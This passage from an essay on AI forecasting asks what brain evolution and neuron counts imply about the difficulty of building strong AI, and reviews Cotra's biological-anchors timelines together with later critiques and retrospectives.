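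They also doubt that an innovation that seems to have happened only once must be improbable, since other lineages may have had the same trait and died out. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved it.

This seriously weakens the inference from late arrival to improbable steps, since Carter had said he could think of no particular reason for a long delay. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that waiting for oxygen would leave room for fewer hard steps, and Mills and colleagues reduce the number to zero. But their account does not show that the steps were easy, because observers would find that each step had happened after conditions allowed it, however unlikely it was. A second, independent origin of life or of complex cells would be much more persuasive evidence that the steps were easy.

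### Which steps an engineer would have to repeat

Even if Carter is right that intelligent life is extremely rare, intelligence could be fairly easy to build. In Mills and colleagues' survey, the five most popular candidates for the unlikely, or "hard", steps in its evolution are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. An engineer with a computer and a power supply can skip the first four. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains would suggest that strong AI is hard to build.

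Shulman and Bostrom argue that the model allows at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. But even one could make human intelligence very hard to find. Erdil suggests that the change from apes to humans was too quick to include any. That holds only if the step could not have happened before apes existed. If its prerequisites were in place much earlier, the step may have taken a very long time to occur.

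The forum essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* relies on this possibility. It supposes that intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. After that, the easy part developed quickly into the modern human mind. The author suspects that no feasible search could find the hard part again, so people would have to copy it from the brain. This fits the timing, but the argument that such a part exists is based on an analogy with problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve in general. One reader objected that much of the reasoning would also apply to chess and object recognition, which programs could already do well enough to be useful. The author answered that those programs are narrow. They were, but that doesn't show that generality needs a part no search can find.

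Dead ends are a more difficult problem for the timing argument. Suppose the first kind of nervous system to appear takes over the available niches, and most kinds can never lead to human-level intelligence. The right kind then has to appear quickly or not at all, so it will always seem to have appeared quickly on planets where human-level intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that they cannot detect this effect with their model. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes the same effect for critical steps that compete with a faster route to a dead end. Its example is the genetic code, where simpler alternatives may have been easier to reach but less able to support complex life.

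The candidate steps most closely related to thinking concern language. Some linguists hold that human language depends on an ability to combine two items into a new unit and then combine that unit with others, without limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that this ability could have been extremely unlikely to evolve if it needed several mutations that were useless separately. Other researchers think that language developed gradually under ordinary selection, as eyes did. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), one of the few later papers to discuss Mills and colleagues' challenge, pairs the genetic code with symbolic language, much as Carter paired the code with a final breakthrough in the brain. Machines have learned to use language from human text, so an engineer can get past this step without knowing how unlikely it was, but only because people already had language.

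## What it shows that humans came first

Only one species on Earth has developed language and gone on to build a technological civilisation. Some people conclude from this that intelligence requires a brain designed like ours. Others conclude that nothing simpler can work, because evolution would otherwise have produced it. Nick Bostrom concludes instead that humans are only just intelligent enough to have started a civilisation.

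### Whether intelligence requires the human design

Natural selection works through small changes to existing animals. It builds on whatever worked first, even when a different starting point would have led to something better. In the vertebrate eye, for instance, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind those cells, but vertebrates have kept the arrangement they inherited.

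Brains have the same kind of history. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares brain evolution to making a battleship out of aeroplane parts, because every new brain has to use components that are half a billion years old. So the human brain is one design that works, and its features may reflect its ancestry more than the needs of intelligence.

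The human brain's components are also less unusual than biologists once thought. Herculano-Houzel argues in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that it is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees, 33 billion for gorillas and 86 billion for humans.

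Primates pack their neurons more tightly than rodents do. Rodent neurons get bigger as their number grows, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times larger, while a primate brain is only 10 or 11 times larger. According to Scientific American, a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Tight packing probably helped our ancestors a great deal, but an engineer building an AI doesn't have to fit neurons into a skull.

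The total number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to cognitive ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), she suggests that these neurons may help to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has only a third as many neurons, and she concludes that the number of neurons in the cortex is what limits cognitive ability.

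Whales are a problem for that conclusion. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. They extrapolated from sampled slices, so the estimate could be well off. But if it is even roughly right, something besides the number of cortical neurons separates people from whales.

Neuron counts also cannot show whether evolution rewired the human brain as it grew. Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo reported in 2013 that overall brain size was closely linked to only about a quarter of the variation in primate brain structure. They also found that particular structures, including the connections of the prefrontal cortex, had become relatively larger in great apes and humans. Herculano-Houzel sees no conflict, because parts of the brain can change in relative size while each still follows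 the primate rule for packing neurons. She may be right, but then the rule does not establish how much new design the human brain needed.

Birds are better evidence that there is more than one way to build a clever brain. Mammals have a cortex with six layers, while much of a bird's forebrain consists of clusters of cells. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. The largest-brained species have as many neurons there as some primates with much bigger brains, or more.

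*Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives counts of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons for parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion for songbirds. These are totals for the whole brain, although Lewis describes them as forebrain counts. An ability like the crow Betty's toolmaking therefore needs neither a layered mammalian cortex nor anything close to the human brain's 86 billion neurons. *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (University of Vienna) suggests that birds evolved densely packed neurons because flying animals need to be light.

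The difference in design may be smaller than it looks. Martin Stacho and colleagues found in 2020 that fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls cross in a grid-like pattern resembling the wiring of the mammalian cortex. In Scientific American, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth makes the broader claim that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. According to the article, such convergence usually suggests a mature design with little room for improvement. The similarity could equally mean that these circuits are the best that can be made from neurons, or that all these animals inherited the beginnings of them. In neither case would it follow that a computer needs the same circuits.

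### Whether a simpler design would already exist

A simpler design might work but never have had a chance to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Another species developing technology would now have to compete with us.

Biologists speak of a priority effect when the outcome depends on which species arrives first. Mills and colleagues describe a case among bacteria, which evolved two unrelated ways of living on light. One is more efficient per unit of light and the other per unit of protein, so neither could drive the other out. Together they leave little room for a third method, so the lack of one does not show that it would be hard to evolve. Human intelligence may likewise have appeared in several related species before one of them eliminated the rest. Researchers still debate whether modern humans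 drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

But humans could only have closed the niche after they appeared. Animals with nervous systems had existed for more than 500 million years before that, and nothing humans did can explain why none of them built a civilisation earlier. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* raises a related objection to the idea that humans simply won a race. Vision, flight and echolocation each evolved several times, but the paper finds little evidence of a worldwide trend towards higher intelligence in which some species had to come first.

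The first workable nervous system may have caused the longer delay by shutting out better ones. Animals with a new, still crude kind of nervous system would have had to compete with animals whose nervous systems had been improving for millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers could get stuck similarly, although people can abandon an approach and try another more easily than evolution can. There is no direct evidence that a better nervous system was ever shut out.

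A more ordinary explanation is that the benefits of intelligence seldom outweigh its drawbacks. Large brains need a lot of energy, and *The Cosmic Zoo* argues that technology also requires skilful hands, a complex society and a long life. A dolphin with a human mind would have great trouble making a fire. The rarity of technology is therefore weak evidence that brains capable of producing it in a different body are rare.

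All this makes it risky to infer much from the absence of a simpler design. If simple, energy-efficient and highly intelligent brains had been easy to evolve, one might have appeared during those 500 million years, so their absence is slight evidence against such designs. But it is almost no evidence against designs that natural selection could not have reached. For example, people routinely copy a trained network from one computer to another, but no animal can copy what it has learned directly into another's brain.

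### Whether humans are only just clever enough

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it.

*How intelligent are we?*, an essay on the blog Technically Exists, argues from timing. Rat-like brains took about 50 million years to evolve into chimpanzee-like ones. Those took about 5 million years to evolve into human brains, with only minor changes in structure, according to the essay. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. If intelligence rose slowly and civilisation followed quickly once intelligence was high enough, the first species to build a civilisation will be barely above the level required. At a steady rate of improvement,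 the past 12,000 years would account for about 0.25 per cent of the change since our chimpanzee-like ancestors.

The weak point is the assumption that civilisation followed quickly. People with bodies like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, and for nearly all that time they hunted and gathered. Then, over a few thousand years, farming began independently in ten or more places, including the Middle East and Mexico. These populations had long been separated, so they are unlikely to have all become cleverer at about the same time. A better explanation is that the last ice age ended and the climate became stable enough for crops. In that case, people had been capable of farming long before they started.

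Defenders of Bostrom's claim can reply that no one farmed during the previous warm period, which ended about 115,000 years ago, so the necessary ability may have appeared during the ice age. Even a delay of 200,000 years is only 4 per cent of 5 million years, so humans could still have been close to the threshold relative to how far they had evolved.

A deeper objection is that no individual crossed the threshold. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely, but did not prepare it the same way. Burke and Wills died, and the one survivor of their party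 lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had brains as good as the Yandruwandha's but lacked knowledge that had taken generations to accumulate.

Anthropologists call the general process cumulative culture. *The elephant in the room* describes its technological side as the gradual build-up of tools and techniques too complex for any one person to invent. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) trace cumulative culture to the way hunter-gatherers live, moving between camps and cooperating with people who are not their relatives, which lets ideas travel and combine. Migliano and Vinicius propose that teaching and accurate copying evolved as adaptations to this kind of society.

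If this is right, a species whose members have more than enough ability for civilisation could still take a very long time to develop one, because its groups are too small or too isolated. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009, not the later book of that title) gives more weight to individual ability and calls human brain power "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The two views are partly compatible, since culture can accumulate only in brains able to absorb it. But Henrich's account removes the reason for thinking that humans must have only the minimum ability civilisation requires. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and built no cities, and nobody can tell whether they lacked the ability or were too few.

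Even if Bostrom is right that people are near the minimum level of ability, their design may be far more complicated than that level requires. A car that can barely climb a hill may have a very complicated engine, and a car with a simpler engine might climb it easily. The claim also doesn't lower the standard for strong AI, which has to match people however close they are to the minimum. It mainly suggests that intelligence well above the human level is possible.

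### What limits a brain and not a computer

Some of the brain's complexity deals with problems that come from being part of an animal. Scientific American describes most of the limits in this table. An engineer can only partly avoid some of them.

| Limit on an evolved brain | What it does to the brain | An engineer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Food | The brain is 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of resting energy, and 65 per cent in newborns | Can use far more power, but has to pay for it and remove the heat |
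| Birth | The head has to fit through the birth canal | No such limit |
| Slow signals | Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40 per cent faster | Electronic signals are much faster, but moving data still takes time and energy |
| Self-assembly | The brain has to grow from one cell, through interactions between cells | Can manufacture the parts and copy the software |
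| Inherited parts | Evolution cannot start again | Can start again |
| Noise | Very thin axons fire at random | Very small transistors also become unreliable |

Noise limits both brains and computer chips. Heat alone can open one of the channels that make a neuron fire. A thick axon has so many channels that it doesn't matter if a few open by accident. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in axons less than 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening by accident can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but take more energy to open. Transistors involve a similar compromise, although chipmakers have been able to redesign them as they shrank.

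Wiring is another shared problem. Communication uses about 80 per cent of the human cortex's energy, and as brains get bigger, each neuron connects directly to a smaller fraction of the others. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that large brains are divided into many specialised areas mainly to cope with this, because neurons that work together can then stay close together. If he is right, someone who copied these areas believing that they produce intelligence would be copying a solution to a wiring problem. Large computers have wiring problems too, and messages between chips caused most of the delay in the Fudan team's simulation, but the best layout for a computer could be quite different from the brain's.

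### What evolution had and engineers lack

The freedom to depart from the brain's design may help engineers less than the table suggests. Evolution, like any search, tends to find the designs that are easiest to reach. If many different designs could produce human-level intelligence, the one that evolved is more likely to come from a large, accessible group than to be a rare exception. Engineers who ignore the brain's design could end up searching among designs that are much harder to find.

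Evolution also had the advantage of testing animals in the real world, which nobody had to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving evolving programs robot bodies so that they could use the real world too. They conclude that this would be far too expensive, and that repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years because the robots would learn at the speed of ordinary life.

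This is a good reason to take the brain seriously as a source of ideas, but how easy a design is to find depends on the method of search. Mutation can easily make an existing part slightly larger, with chemistry doing much of the building. Engineers can easily repeat one operation identically a billion times, which cells cannot do. A design that evolved through gradual improvements might therefore be very hard to write by hand, and evolution could have been unable to reach some designs that suit engineers.

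### Birds and aeroplanes

Moravec's comparison with flight suggests that engineers can match an evolved ability without copying the animal. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument more specific by imagining a sceptic in the late 1800s. The sceptic says that flying machines must be far off because birds flap, grow new feathers, steer in ways nobody understands and soar for long distances without moving their wings. All of this was true of birds, but aeroplanes arrived soon afterwards without most of these abilities.

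Kokotajlo thinks that arguments from the brain's complexity, mystery or efficiency make the same mistake. Suppose a very simple artificial network could match a person if it were ten times the size of a brain and trained ten times as long. Brains would still look as they do now, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances. Evolution would have favoured instincts and clever shortcuts instead. To show that strong AI is far off, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain that is both necessary for strong AI and unlikely to be achieved soon.

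Kokotajlo gives an example of such an argument. People learn from far less data than artificial networks do, and perhaps no machine could run a company or lead an army without learning as efficiently as people. If decades of research have failed to close the gap and larger networks narrow it only slowly, strong AI could be a long way off. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but is not convinced by it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need the energy efficiency of birds, which aeroplanes turned out not to need.

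With an assistant, he also collected the power and weight of engines from the period and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He infers that the engine determined the decade of the first powered flight, while insight and experiment determined who achieved it. More power would not have made a bad design fly, and he says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine 100 times stronger. But that much extra power would have made it much easier to find a design that worked.

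*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* gives birds more emphasis in the story. The Wright brothers studied birds, worked out simple models of lift, tested them in a wind tunnel and built gliders before they built an aeroplane. On this account, they took a principle from birds without copying details such as feathers. The two versions agree about what happened but differ over how much the borrowed principle mattered. Kokotajlo's engine data cannot settle that, because they do not show when people would have flown without the principle.

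The comparison with flight is weakest where it matters most for strong AI. By 1900 engineers could measure lift and drag and calculate roughly how much power a given machine would need. Kokotajlo proposes size and training time as the corresponding quantities for intelligence, but nobody has an equation for how much of each is enough. Aeroplanes also do a much narrower range of things than birds. They carry heavy loads quickly over long distances, but an airliner cannot land on a branch or catch an insect in the air. Strong AI covers a far wider range of tasks, so building it is more like building one machine that can do everything a bird does in the air.

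Flight is also a single case, and a famous success. Biologists' long effort to make a living cell has gone far less well. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to survey other attempts to build things that evolution had already produced.

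## From brain figures to training costs and dates

Nobody can calculate how much computation strong AI needs, so forecasters have often started from the amount that a brain uses. They then predict a date for strong AI by working out when computers will supply that much.

### Waiting for a computer as fast as a brain

The older forecasts consider only the compute needed to run an AI, not to train it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at about 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of his later estimate. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. In 2001 Kurzweil put the brain at 2×10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

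A poor estimate of the brain's computing power has a limited effect on a forecast of this kind. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a thousandfold error moves the date by only 15 years. But supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second well before 2010, and this did not lead to the software for strong AI.

Comparing speeds also leaves out the computation needed for training. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was already fast enough to run a finished program that needed 10^16 FLOP/s, but producing that program by machine learning might have taken the same computer billions of years.

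### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimate assumes the methods of 2020, or ones that researchers could develop in a few more years. TAI is a slightly different target from strong AI, because a system could have that effect while people made up for some of its weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

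Her simplest anchor is the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

She allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to get from birth to peak productivity. DeepMind had already spent roughly $1 million using about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Taken literally, the lifetime anchor meant that several companies could have afforded to train transformative AI in 2020.

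Cotra thought this figure was too low and raised it twice. Machine-learning systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read as much text as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. For reasons like these, she raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27, and called the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary. She then ruled out everything below 10^23 and gave less weight to values between 10^23 and 10^27, because a company would probably have trained such a system already if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to 10^28.

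The forecast figure is therefore 10,000 times the biological one. She was right to distrust the raw figure, because GPT-4 was not strong AI even though OpenAI later used roughly 3×10^25 FLOP to train it, about 30 times the lifetime total.

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors based on artificial networks of roughly the brain's size. For these, she assumed a network that runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. To estimate its number of parameters, or adjustable values, she noted that existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per run. Between 0.1 and 10 runs per second seemed enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. These figures give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3×10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

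The training compute is then

FLOP per second × seconds per sample × number of samples.

In existing networks, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The seconds per sample are what Cotra calls the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the network has made it better. A network that predicts the next word gets its answer almost at once, but someone learning to run a company may wait years. She considered short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. For the medium horizon, her median corresponds to about 10^14 samples:

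10^16 × 3×10^4 × 10^14 = 3×10^34 FLOP.

Fugaku would need more than two billion years to do this.

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Evolution may have selected for abilities that pay off only over years, such as learning a difficult new skill, and a network might have to train over similar periods to acquire them. But a network trained to predict text may learn concepts it can use in much longer tasks.

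She illustrated the uncertainty with a simple model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, but more than four years if it is 20 per cent. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth, and neuroscience could do little to settle it.

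The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and the brain-like running speed but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8. This greatly reduces the number of training samples needed. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact system, and checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost, about $2 million of training should have been enough to teach a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games quickly. Researchers had tried to build such fast learners, without much success.

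| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
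| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since they first evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal judgements. They imply an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might put the chance at a third. It is slightly inaccurate to call all six anchors biological. The three horizon anchors base the size of the network on the brain, but the differences between them come from assumptions about training. The highest of their medians is ten million times the lowest.

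### Turning a requirement into a year

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how Cotra got from these amounts to dates. She combined three trends:

- The price of computation. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price to halve every 2.5 years.
- Spending on a single training run. She expected this to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of national income.
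- Algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. She expected the requirement to halve every two to three years.

Suppose that the requirement in 2020 was 10^33 FLOP, which would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars. If algorithms and prices both improve at a rate of one halving every 2.5 years, each has eight halvings by 2040. Eight halvings are a factor of 256, so the cost in 2040 is

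$10^16 / (256 × 256) ≈ $150 billion.

Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 reaches about $180 billion in 2040, so that is roughly when somebody could afford the training run. Until spending reaches its limit, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by only about two and a half years under these trends, so anchors that differ by many powers of ten can produce dates within a few decades of each other.

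Cotra's full model, which spreads probability over all the anchors, gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Alexander tried changing the inputs. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, changed the genome anchor's weight, cut the spending limit to 0.1 per cent of national income, and assumed lower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computation and faster improvement in algorithms. The median moved only to about 2065. Some of his changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so this apparent robustness does not show how much the forecast depended on any single input.

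### Whether the brain's consumption is relevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued mainly that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn little about how much an AI system needs from how much a brain uses. As a comparison, he said that nobody would forecast strong AI for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts of electrical power, about what a brain uses. He thought the same inference looks more reasonable for computation only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use it.

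On his account, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available hardware, but knowledge is much harder to plot. Biology provides at most one data point on how the hardware needed varies with knowledge, and it comes from a process that worked without any knowledge.

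Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the latest in a series of similar mistakes. Moravec had used the computation of a single brain. Around 2006, someone Yudkowsky doesn't name had instead estimated the computation of evolution at about 10^43 operations and concluded that strong AI was a long way off. Each forecaster believed that the previous one had merely chosen the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky included his own failed forecast from 1999, when, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that improves itself and surpasses people. He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median roughly did.

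He added that such estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Knowledge about AI accumulates, and companies look for the cheapest way to get a result, so they will probably not use the expensive method a forecast is based on. He also did not think a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent this. If algorithms had simply become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, researchers with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power could have matched everything AI did in 2021. He found that conclusion absurd because some of those achievements depended on ideas that nobody had in 2006.

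The comparison with electrical power is a little unfair, because computation is much closer to the work a mind does. A program allowed more operations can do anything it could do with fewer, while extra watts might only produce heat. But Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't mean AI needs as much computation as a brain uses. His 2006 example also shows a difficulty for the forecast, since a new idea can achieve something that no affordable amount of extra hardware would have.

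Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that most of these criticisms were aimed at a claim Cotra had not made. She argued that once developers could afford to train a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020, somebody would probably have succeeded either that way or in a cheaper one. She did not assume that developers would actually use those methods. Karnofsky therefore valued the anchors for bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. On this reading, an expensive and clumsy method is a sensible choice because it gives a soft upper limit.

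He was also more generous about the earlier forecasts. He argued that if strong AI arrives within a few decades of 2010, Moravec's 1988 prediction will look impressive, since most people at the time assumed it was not near. He did not think the record of forecasts fits Platt's law closely, and his own median was about 40 years away. He added that the anchors gave no positive reason for people who expected AI sooner on other grounds to change their minds.

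Such an upper limit holds only if the expensive method would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, and suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought methods similar to current ones, refined over decades, probably would work. AI systems have since improved far beyond GPT-3, which supports Karnofsky's view, although developers have added training methods that Yudkowsky's prediction did not cover.

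The soft limit also fits poorly with the headline date. Cotra considered treating her probabilities as underestimates but used them as a rough central estimate, because problems with data, testing and regulation could cause delays that her model left out. A central estimate needs a different defence from an upper limit, and Yudkowsky's arguments are stronger against the central estimate.

It is also possible to accept Cotra's trends without accepting her conclusion. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the results of putting predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament into her model. With inputs from the superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, the model gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' own estimate was 3.75 per cent. Evidently they doubted that compute alone would be enough for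 transformative AI, or expected other obstacles.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model added little to the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If the price falls for long enough, people will be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to replay evolution. He mentioned almost in passing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was based on very little research.

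### How the forecast has fared

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks nostalgebraist overemphasized cheaper chips, which were one background assumption among many, but was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. The important number turned out to be the one for algorithmic progress.

He drew on a report card that John Crox published in 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but the measured factor was 10.7. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so if developers use four times as many FLOP and each FLOP achieves three times as much, effective compute grows twelvefold.

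Most of the difference comes from better algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 3 times. This accounts for a factor of 2.3 out of the total factor of about 3. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from faster growth in physical compute, partly because developers lengthened their training runs, which her model did not include. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close.

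Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained successive image classifiers until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the network that had won a major contest in 2012. A 2019 design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 per cent a year. Cotra lowered this rate to about 30 per cent, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a simple test of image recognition but not at a transformative system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

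Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold, depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy or a hard task. They have already found most of the improvements for easy tasks, but more remain to be found for the most advanced AI. Cotra had expected slower progress on the harder problem, so she adjusted the figure in the wrong direction.

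The measured rate has problems too. Crox warns that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than the number of FLOP, may differ between abilities, and may not act as a simple multiplier on compute. The figure of "three times a year" summarizes many separate improvements and may not apply to everything strong AI must do.

In the example with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, the training run becomes affordable in about 2030 instead of 2040 if only the rate of algorithmic progress changes, from one halving every 2.5 years to a threefold gain every year. If only the requirement changed, it would have to be almost 10,000 times smaller to bring the date forward that far.

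Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed the problem by 2022. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and criticised her for using single values for such rates while using wide ranges for the anchors. This made the forecast less uncertain than it should have been. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by that year.

### How much the anchors mattered

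Alexander concludes that the choice of anchor made little difference. In Cotra's model, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network hardly changes the estimated date. This supports her decision to average over many possibilities, although he admits it could have been luck.

He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and are still not strong AI. That doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is how long a network has to wait for feedback during training, not how long a task the finished system can complete. If a system trained largely to predict the next word could do tasks that take people hours, that would be evidence that short-horizon training works better than Cotra feared. But developers now also train systems on longer tasks, so current systems don't settle the question.

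Crox's calculation complicates the claim that anchors matter little. He was updating a newer model that Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He also included a feedback loop that Cotra had left out, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. His model originally put full automation at around 2040.

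Alexander reports that the model gives about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes to reach that date. The first, faster growth in effective compute, moved the date only to late 2034. The second cut the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms, and on its own moved the date to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028. After allowing for slower and faster scenarios, Crox settled on around 2030.

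Crox based the lower requirement on existing AI systems rather than on biology. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the work in AI research and development, and estimated that developers had used the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP to train them. He then used Davidson's assumptions about how much more compute it takes to automate the rest. The guess of 2.5 per cent is very uncertain, and he tried values from 1 to 10 per cent. But people can test these systems, which gives his guess an advantage over a guess about how long a brain-sized network must wait for feedback.

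The largest error anyone has identified in Cotra's forecast was about algorithmic progress, and no discovery about the brain would have corrected it. The training requirement mattered less than its enormous range suggests, because growth is exponential, but lowering it by nearly four powers of ten still moved the date in Davidson's model by eight years.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected strong AI well before 2050, either because existing methods would pay off quickly or because researchers would find a new approach. Forecasts have moved in his direction. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that models based on compute gave central estimates in the 2030s. But in Alexander's judgement, this shift came from the growth that Cotra was trying to measure, without the upheaval in methods that Yudkowsky thought would make her calculations irrelevant.

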